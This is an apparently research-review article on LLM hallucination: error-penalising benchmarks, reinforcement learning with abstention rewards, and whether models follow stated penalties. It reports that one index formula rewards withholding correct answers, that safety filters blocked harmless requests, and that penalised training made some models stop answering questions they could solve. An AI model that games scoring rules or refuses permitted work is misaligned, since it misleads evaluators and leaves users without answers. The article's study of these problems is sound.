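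Google's models changed in the other direction. At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of the best model, which puts it near 80% or higher. In April 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. The lowest is now 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google went from near the bottom of a public ranking to the top within about a year. We would expect this if rankings influence companies, but the timing alone can't establish that this ranking influenced Google.

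A low hallucination rate may reflect low coverage. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon isn't among the top three net scores, so it can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. Whether it is better than Claude Fable 5.2 depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of L = 3, Claude's score would be 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Gemini would beat that with only 50% right and 2% wrong.

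### How much the penalty counts in the overall ranking

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests achieve little while the main scoreboards reward guessing. There has been some progress. Anthropic reported a net score with the same +1 and −1 values in its system card (the technical document accompanying a release) for Claude Opus 4.6. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking based on nine tests.

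According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, however, the Index doesn't use the net score. It gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to the hallucination rate subtracted from 1. If a model gets a share a of the questions right, w wrong, and leaves n unanswered or partly answered, the test adds

10a + 5 × n/(n + w)

points out of a possible 15. For a model with 50% right, 20% wrong and 30% unanswered, one more answer raises this total only if it has a better than 63% chance of being right. So the formula does discourage guessing.

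At high accuracy, this score can reward a model for withholding a correct answer. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 neither, gets 7.9 + 5 × 9/21 = 10.04 points. If it withheld one of its correct answers, it would get 7.8 + 5 × 10/22 = 10.07, because the extra abstention lowers its hallucination rate from 12/21 to 12/22. The gain is tiny, and probably nobody will train a model to exploit it. The plain net score doesn't have this flaw, because withholding a correct answer always lowers it by a point.

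Seven of the other eight tests in the Index still work in the old way, in that the lowest score on a task is zero, which is also what a model gets for doing nothing. Some of these have strict rules about mistakes. AutomationBench-AA, which sets office tasks across several business applications, gives zero for a task if the model breaks anything it was supposed to leave alone. This discourages reckless steps only once the model has completed part of the task, because before that it has no credit to lose.

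The remaining test, AA-Briefcase, gives the model long business projects. The model can abandon a task it has concluded is impossible, but the instructions warn it not to do this "to escape difficulty". None of the nine tests is listed as an open-rubric test.

Outside the Index, Artificial Analysis runs a legal work test that it built with the legal AI company Harvey. A document that meets every requirement still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. This rule favors leaving out a doubtful citation when the task doesn't require it. If the task does require a citation, the document scores zero whether the model omits it or invents it.

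### Being right every time

A headline accuracy figure also doesn't show how often a model gets the same question right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models tried every task six times.

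The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter measure is the probability that sixteen tries, four at each of the four variants in a family, are all correct. The same models averaged 85.8% on that measure, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A single mistake in a model's 24 tries at a family lowers its score for that family to one third, because that is the chance that four tries drawn from its six at the affected variant are all correct. This magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

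Part of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on each try, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. It does much better than that because its errors are concentrated on the same tasks. With four tries, it solves 97.9% of the tasks at least once, barely more than with one try, so almost all its failures are on tasks it gets wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from tasks that a model fails on all six tries, and the other half from tasks it sometimes gets right.

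The difference affects which errors the consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment can catch. Asking the same question twice can catch an error that the model makes only some of the time. If the model gets the question wrong every time, the check catches the error only when the wrong answers differ.

These results don't give the error rate in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Most of the wrong answers (73%) were mistakes in interpreting images, which have little to do with the invented birthdays and acronyms discussed so far. Human raters also made mistakes. With one attempt and no tools, they got 90.8% of the original tasks right, even after the researchers had dropped those that fewer than three of four raters could solve.

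The exam also counts an abstention as a failure. Models rarely abstained, declining to give a definite answer in only 4% of the failures classed as wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points on the strict measure because safety filters blocked some harmless requests. Counting those as failures is reasonable, since a blocked request doesn't help the user, but it means the exam measures consistent success and not whether a model abstains when it would probably be wrong.

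### Would customers put up with it?

Benchmarks are only one of the pressures on a developer. In September 2025 Wei Xing objected to OpenAI's proposal on commercial grounds, arguing that users may prefer a chatbot that answers confidently and that measuring uncertainty takes computing power. If that is right, a company could lose customers by building the kind of model that a better benchmark rewards.

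In the SimpleQA experiment, with the consistency check and no stated rubric, the four models would have answered "I don't know" to between 30% and 49% of the questions. That is a lot, but SimpleQA is a hard test, and the models would probably decline fewer everyday questions. The check would have removed between two and four wrong answers for every right answer it removed. For Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest ratio, the check is worth using if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

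A lawyer checking a citation surely meets that condition, but someone settling a pub argument may not. Users notice an "I don't know" immediately but may never find out that a date was wrong, so they could favor the guessing model even when it serves them worse. Benchmark scores don't measure how many would, because nobody in these tests is choosing which chatbot to pay for. The legal test built with Harvey does suggest, though, that some professional customers want hallucinations to count heavily.

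The objection about cost is weaker. The consistency check needs two answers and a comparison, which more than doubles the calls to the model. But the experiment, with four models and five versions of every question, cost Kalai and colleagues $2,778.56, or about three cents per question in each version. That is negligible for a legal brief, though it would add up over billions of casual chats.

Some kinds of caution need no extra model calls. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions in a single pass, and an open rubric adds only a sentence or two to the prompt.

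Extra computation doesn't always make a model more reliable, either. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the strict measure rose from 74.3% to 92.4% when it was allowed to reason for longer, using an average of 204 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 14. Gemini 4 Neon did no better with more tokens, scoring 86.8% with 787 and 85.8% with 9,852.

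## Does training with penalties for errors reduce hallucination?

A benchmark that deducts points for errors changes how models rank, but a developer can change how a model behaves by using the same scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. Several research groups have tried this since 2025, mostly on small open models, and it reduced false answers, often by half or more. Most of that reduction came from models abstaining rather than answering correctly, and a few models stopped answering almost entirely.

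### How a reward changes a model's answers

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training question, the model writes a group of replies, often eight. A checker compares each reply with a reference answer and assigns a reward. In mathematics the checker can be a simple program. For factual questions it is usually another language model, because "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" are the same answer. The algorithm then works out each reply's advantage:

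advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and replies with a negative advantage become less likely. It limits how much a single update can change the model, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. Only differences within a group matter, so if every reply earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

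*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects abstention, using a group of two replies, an "I don't know" and a fabrication. A binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both replies get −1, both advantages are zero, and training favors neither reply. A three-way reward gives the abstention 0 and the fabrication −1. The mean reward is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the fabrication −1.

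If the group also includes a correct reply, the mean under the binary reward rises to −1/3, and the abstention, still at −1, is below average. An abstention always gets the lowest reward available, so its advantage is either zero or negative. Over thousands of questions, training makes abstentions rarer.

Under a three-way reward the advantage can have either sign. Suppose a group of G replies has c correct answers and w wrong ones, and a wrong answer costs L points. The group mean is (c − Lw)/G, so an abstention is above average when Lw > c, which is the same as

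c/(c + w) < L/(1 + L).

This is the same confidence threshold, except that it applies to the model's success rate over its own attempts rather than its probability of being right. For example, if L = 1 and eight replies consist of two correct answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions, the advantages are about +1.5 for the correct answers, +0.3 for the abstentions and −0.9 for the wrong answers. If four answers were correct and two wrong, the abstentions would be below average and the model would learn to answer.

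### One point off for a wrong answer

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. In the main setup, the model also receives retrieved documents, which may not contain the answer.

| Per 100 CRAG questions | Before training | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.8 | 60.3 | 56.6 |
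| Wrong | 43.5 | 39.5 | 19.4 |
| Abstained | 7.7 | 0.2 | 24.0 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 53% | 60% | 74% |

Training with the three-way reward more than halved the model's errors and added about eight correct answers per hundred. The added correct answers came from practice at the task, presumably at finding answers in the documents, rather than from the penalty, since the binary reward added even more. When the model had to answer from memory, the three-way reward cut errors from 44.5 to 16.3 per hundred, while correct answers fell from 40.1 to 38.7.

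The model abstained more often on hard questions. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the other 15.5%. The model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of the questions in this subset wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions +0.5 or −0.5 in training, and concluded that 0 was best. But they ranked the results by correct minus wrong answers, a score that also gives abstentions 0. If each abstention had earned half a point, the model trained at +0.5 would have come out ahead, 51.6 to 49.2, so the best reward depends on which score the developer cares about.

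The largest model trained, Llama 3.3 70B, improved less, because a larger model starts with fewer errors for the penalty to remove. Averaged over four sets of questions, its errors fell from 28.6 to 21.0 per hundred, while its accuracy on all questions barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.9%. On the same tests, GPT-5 made more errors than the trained Llama model (28.3 per hundred) but got many more questions right (65.1%).

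No one has published a comparable experiment on a leading commercial model. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that the companies train these models with reinforcement learning but don't document the rewards. A three-way reward may or may not have contributed to Google's rise in the AA-Omniscience ranking.

### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. It uses the rewards +1, 0 and −L, and they trained a separate copy of a model for each value of L. They began with logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 of these puzzles.

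The model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The penalized models abstained on 5% to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, although the prompts didn't label the difficulty. In a later test with more random sampling, the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. The remaining 3% or so were wrong or unreadable.

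They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Penalty L | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on answered | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 67% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 91% |

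The first point of penalty removes about six wrong answers for each correct one lost. Raising L from 5 to 10 removes 2.5 wrong answers per hundred but loses 19 correct ones. The true error rates are a little lower than the table shows, because the checker marked some answers wrong for their notation alone. But the researchers picked the best stage of each training run using the same problems they report results on, which makes the results look slightly better than they are.

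No single model was best at every penalty. On the puzzles, the best model for a given penalty was usually the one trained with that penalty or a neighboring one. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 points per puzzle when errors weren't penalized and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The L = 10 model scored 0.56 at that 20-point penalty. On MATH, the matching model scored highest at three of the five penalties, and a neighboring model was narrowly best at the other two.

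Results on medical exam questions were much less encouraging. These questions mostly test recall, so more reasoning can't make up for a missing fact. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B answered about half of them correctly. At L = 2 it answered 21% of the questions and got 75.5% of those right, and at L = 5 it answered 7% and got 87% of those right. At L = 10 it abstained on 99.6%, which may well have been the correct policy, since none of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy required at this penalty.

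### What happened to the wrong answers

The fairest way to measure a penalty's effect is to compare a model trained with the penalty to the same model trained on the same questions without it. The next table makes this comparison for several experiments. One of them, from *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tests the three-way reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

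| Experiment, change per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Errors removed per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG with documents, L = 1 | −3.7 | −20.1 | +23.8 | 5.4 |
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG from memory, L = 1 | −4.1 | −40.9 | +45.0 | 10 |
| Gao and colleagues, NaturalQuestions, L = 1 | −21.4 | −32.2 | +53.6 | 1.5 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH, L = 1 | −0.9 | −5.2 | +6.1 | 6 |
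| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH, L = 10 | −25.6 | −8.7 | +34.3 | 0.3 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, medical questions, L = 2 | −34.2 | −44.7 | +78.9 | 1.3 |

Correct answers fell in every row. These are net changes, so a few answers may have switched between wrong and right, but there is no sign that the penalty gave any of these models new knowledge. Training taught them to withhold answers, and the last column shows how well they selected which answers to withhold.

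Mohamadi and colleagues checked the models' choices of which problems to decline by measuring how the model trained without a penalty did on those problems. On MATH, it solved 88.5% of all problems, 75.2% of those that the L = 10 model declined, and only 33.6% of those that the L = 1 model declined. Most of the problems that the L = 10 model declined were therefore solvable, but abstaining was still the right choice at a penalty of ten points per error.

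No model reached zero errors while still answering a useful share of questions. The L = 10 model came closest, on computer-generated logic puzzles that closely resembled its training set. It answered about two thirds of them and got more than 99% of those right. On MATH, the lowest error rate was 2.8% of all problems, and errors were far more common on factual questions.

Abstaining can lead to more correct answers if it triggers a useful next step, such as another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the L = 1 puzzle model again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while the model trained without a penalty reached only about 88%, even with a majority vote over many attempts. The model had learned to abstain on puzzles that were worth retrying. Wrong answers also rose, to about 7%. On MATH, repeated asking did no better than majority voting, though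 it needed far fewer attempts.

### Rewarding an honest confidence report

A developer can also let the model answer everything and train it to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a reward called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

This is the Brier score with a point added for a correct answer, which removes the incentive to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

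With the log score, the extra point wouldn't be enough. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns half a point on average for correctness but loses 0.69 for uncertainty, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so the model would score higher by giving that.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with an ordinary correctness reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR, compared with 37 with the ordinary reward.

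RLCR therefore left the number of wrong answers about the same but made the model's stated confidence more accurate. That confidence was still only moderately good at picking out individual errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the model lowering its overall confidence to match its overall accuracy.

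To turn RLCR into a way of abstaining, one can discard any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues did this on MATH and compared the results with their own models, counting a wrong answer as −L:

| Penalty L | RLCR: correct / wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: correct / wrong | Advantage of Reinforced Hesitation, points per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 | 88.5 / 11.4 | −0.3 |
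| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 | 87.6 / 6.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 85.8 / 6.1 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 | 81.8 / 5.2 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 2.8 | +18.6 |

A perfectly calibrated RLCR model would in theory make the same choices as a model trained on the penalty, but the actual model's confidence reports were too coarse. Its results at L = 2 and L = 5 are almost identical, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between 67% and 83%. At L = 10, it would have scored about six points more with the cut-off meant for L = 5, so about a third of its deficit there came from applying the theoretical threshold to imperfect confidence reports.

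The comparison comes from the inventors of one of the two methods and covers one model and one subject. RLCR also has a practical advantage that the scores don't measure, because a single model works for every penalty and the user can choose the threshold after training. Reinforced Hesitation needs a new training run for each penalty.

### Models that stopped answering

At L = 20, the puzzle model in Reinforced Hesitation ended up abstaining on every puzzle. The L = 10 model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training, but it recovered and later abstained on only 10%. Always abstaining scores 0, which is better than losing points but poor for a model that can solve most of the puzzles.

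This also happens with small penalties. Gao and colleagues traced it to the groups of replies that GRPO learns from. Early in training on difficult questions, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions in them have a positive advantage. The model becomes more likely to abstain on all kinds of questions before it has had much chance to learn which ones it can answer. Once it always abstains, all its rewards are identical, every advantage is zero, and training can't make it start answering again. In one setup, with 64 questions per update, the model reached 100% abstention within the early steps.

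Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how a model can collapse into almost always abstaining. Let a be the probability that the model answers. The reward's pull on the tendency to answer is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half but only about 0.01 when a is 1%. The penalty for drifting from the original model should pull the model back towards answering, but this pull contains the same factor and fades just as fast. Collapse also requires that answering every question would lose points on average, and that learning to abstain on one question makes the model abstain on others. Without that spillover, the model would settle on the right choice for each question separately.

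A developer could easily miss that the model is ceasing to answer, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as this happens, which looks like steady improvement on the training curve. Che and colleagues found that within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-weight model had stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve. A 7-billion-weight model eventually began answering again, but they ran that experiment only once.

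They also found that GRPO can cancel the penalty a developer has chosen. Suppose a group has seven abstentions and one wrong answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A lone correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, every penalty works like L = 1. Reinforced Hesitation used a variant of GRPO that skips the division, so its penalties kept their size.

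Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always report its confidence, as RLCR does, and applying the threshold only when people use the model. The model then has to give an answer in every reply during training, so it can't learn to stop answering. This is a good reason to prefer RLCR where collapse is likely, even though direct penalties did better on MATH, where the model could already solve most of the problems.

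Gao and colleagues keep abstention as a choice but change its reward. If at least one reply in the group is correct, an abstention costs as much as an error. If none is, it earns as much as a correct answer. They also train in two stages, the first of which uses a plain correctness reward on half of the questions so that the model gets used to answering. On NaturalQuestions, with Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

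| Per 100 questions | Before training | Three-way reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.7 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| Wrong | 55.3 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Abstained | 6.0 | 53.6 | 40.6 |

KARL recovers correct answers but allows more errors. It scores 26.0 points to the three-way reward's 23.4 at L = 1, but −7.4 to 0.4 at L = 3. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scores lower than the three-way reward even at L = 1. KARL's reward encourages some guessing because it penalizes abstaining in any group of responses that includes a correct answer. A model that gets a question right one time in five will produce at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight.

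Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three-way reward but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. This encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. The measured benefit is slight. Their method beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, about what chance would give, and they ran the training only once. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) combines a similar reward based on difficulty with a deduction when a batch of replies contains too many refusals.

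A faulty checker can cause the same collapse. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to grade answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

Some models instead never learn to abstain. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained a two-billion-weight model on MATH. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, so the algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training the model never abstained. When they first showed the model examples of "I don't know", it did abstain, but its correct answers fell from 46% to 35%. On multiple-choice medical questions, where "I don't know" was one of the options, the same model abstained on every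 question at a penalty equivalent to L = 1.9. Their tests had only about 100 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### New kinds of question

A model trained to abstain on one kind of question may abstain on questions of another kind that it could have answered. The three-way reward in the tests by Gao and colleagues cut Llama's errors on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 4.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 55.8% to 39.0%. On hard reasoning tasks, the model began abstaining 28% of the time and lost 11 points of accuracy. RLCR's confidence reports were also less accurate on unfamiliar data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points on HotpotQA and 21 across six unfamiliar datasets, though ordinary training left a gap of 46 on those six.

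Results were better for the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, which made errors on 12.7% of school mathematics problems instead of 16.3% and got slightly more of them right. A model trained simply to copy "I don't know" for questions it had failed did much worse, abstaining on 91% of the mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning does seem to teach something more general than a habit of declining to answer, but how well it transfers varies a good deal between experiments.

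All of these training questions had correct answers. Users also ask questions with false premises or missing details, and questions that nobody can answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, which the training covered.

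This is what GRPO's arithmetic predicts, because the usual reward for reasoning training is binary. The models may still detect that a problem can't be solved. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable, but often answer even when it isn't.

A three-way reward only partly corrects this. When Pan and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on a Llama model trained with that reward, it abstained on 65.5% of the mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, but on only 46.7% of a set of questions with false premises. They didn't report the untrained model's results, so it isn't clear how much of the abstention came from the penalty.

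## Do models follow an error penalty stated in the prompt?

A developer could write the penalty into the question, as an open rubric does, and let a single model adjust instead of training a separate model for every penalty. Most models tested this way hardly reacted to the size of the penalty, but they reacted strongly to how the prompt described abstaining.

### What it takes to follow a stated threshold

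Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. Moon lists three conditions for the model to benefit from following this rule. It must have the option to abstain. It must compare the threshold with a probability, rather than just treat the rule as a general call for caution. It must also have a usable estimate of its own chance of being right and base its decision on that estimate.

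A high abstention rate shows only that a model can abstain. A model that abstains on 80% of questions when the threshold is 75% looks careful, but it is ignoring the threshold if it still abstains on 80% when the threshold is 10%.

A better test is to ask the same questions at several thresholds. As long as the stated threshold doesn't change the model's estimate of its chance of being correct, raising the threshold can only make a model that follows the rule switch from answering to abstaining. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 and answers it at t = 0.9 is therefore breaking the rule. Passing this test doesn't prove compliance, though, because a model that ignores the threshold and always makes the same choice will also pass.

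### Penalties from 1 to 100

Before training their own models, Mohamadi and colleagues prompted 11 existing ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They stated the scoring rule in the prompt, with a penalty L of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and told the model to maximize its expected reward. In a control prompt, they allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention points.

On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 replies. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100 points per error, even a model that is wrong only 6% of the time averages 0.94 − 6 = −5.06 points per question, while always abstaining scores 0. On school mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained.

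The exceptions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the models were much less accurate. GPT-4o's abstention rate there rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at L = 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models responded to the penalty, but weakly for a threshold of 99%.

On a mathematics problem about two people's salaries, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the wording was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then answered 99,076.92, which the paper marks as wrong. But that is exactly the total if both salaries rose by 40%, so the answer key may be wrong. At L = 100, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure the grader will agree. If more than 1% of the answer keys are wrong, even a model with perfect arithmetic can't justify that much confidence across the whole test.

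Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were, and varied the error penalty from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions. The models' abstention rate barely changed. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The mismatch was clear on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets. At penalties of 10 or more, where answering requires at least 91% confidence, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, but it kept answering. Its choices to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence on only 26% of the questions. When the researchers applied the threshold to its stated confidence to decide which answers to count and which to treat as abstentions, its score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

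All ten models did better with the threshold applied from outside, but still did worse than if they had abstained on every question. Wang and colleagues stress that models fail to act on the uncertainty they report. On questions this hard, the models also reported too much confidence. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

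### Wording matters more than the number

Moon tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, at three training stages each, making 12 versions in total. The prompts used the rule from the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, under which the model gets t points for abstaining and should abstain if its probability of being correct is below t. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 short factual questions.

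| Abstention rate | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small models, rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 small models, with "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, rule only | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, with "I abstain" line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from 0.5 to 0.9, lowered the rate by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

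A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. But four other open models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, had plenty of room, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points. Lack of room also can't explain why abstention fell when the line was absent.

Other changes in wording also had large effects. At t = 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35% abstention and another to 10%. A line that told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold or points, led to 55%, almost three times the rate under the scoring rule itself.

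Without the "I abstain" line, the models broke the rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions by making decisions in an impossible order, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Some of this may be noise, since changing the number in the prompt could tip a close decision either way. Moon's design also can't exclude the possibility that the stated threshold might change a model's estimate of its chances of being right.

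A good score doesn't show that a model follows the stated penalty either. OLMo 2 32B, a larger model that Moon also tested, averaged 0.33 points per question at L = 3, well above constant abstention. But its abstention rate hardly changed between t = 0.5 (40% of questions) and t = 0.9 (37%). It scored well at L = 3 because its usual abstention rate happened to suit that penalty.

Three studies of commercial models also found that wording had a large effect. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models abstain. On questions that Gemini 3 Flash had reliably solved with the correct option present, it picked one of the remaining options 31% of the time when the prompt gave only the point values. When the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid, that rate fell to 9%. Raising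 the penalty from half a point to two points left the rate between 9% and 10%.

The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. A correct answer earned 4 points in this test, so with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, answering is worthwhile once confidence exceeds just 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that gives an option a 50% chance should choose it in all three cases. The instruction about invalid options also gave the model the useful information that the right answer might be missing.

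In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026), about half of the questions were unanswerable because the researchers had altered the image or the text. On one set of these questions, adding a clause that described the consequences of errors raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate from 0.5% to 21.6%, and GPT-5's from 3.0% to 23.0%. Claude's new abstentions were mostly on unanswerable questions. It declined 42% of these, up from 1%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by only one point. Asking GPT-5 for a confidence score, without mentioning consequences, raised its abstention rate about as much as the clause did, to 25.2%. The study didn't vary the size of the penalty.

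In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt to ask the model for a confidence score, tell it the points for each outcome, and give it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p > 0.7.

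On a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% and got 53% of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. That is a large improvement, but a calibrated model that followed the payoffs would be wrong on at most 30% of its answers. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and got 22% of those wrong. Llama 3 8B, given the same instruction, answered only 0.2% of the questions.

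Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had the strongest influence on how selectively models answered. According to Moon, it mattered far more than the error penalty. Some of this difference is expected, because even a model that calculated perfectly would react more to a change in the reward than to an equal change in the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns g and an error loses b, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds (g + b)/(1 + b). Starting from g = 0.4 and b = 1, adding 0.1 to the reward raises this threshold from 0.70 to 0.75, while adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it only to 0.714.

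### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate well how likely it is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated a probability from 20% to 95% that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. To follow the rule, the model only had to compare two numbers in the prompt.

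The 12 small models still barely followed the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires, they averaged 0.037. The scale gives low scores to gradual responses, so a model that became steadily more willing to answer as the probability rose could score only 0.22, even with its switching points in the right places. But the switching points were wrong too. The final OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than to abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold t was 0.5, and at 68% when t was 0.9. For the final Tulu 3, the estimated switching point fell slightly as the threshold rose.

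The models did better when Moon removed the question and answer and described the choice abstractly. The three Tulu 3 versions then scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 before. When the prompt included a real answer, they gave their own assessment of it about as much weight as the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its failure looks more like an inability to apply the threshold.

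Some larger models could make the comparison but didn't use it when answering questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test and Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, scored 0.31. But when they decided about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line present, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

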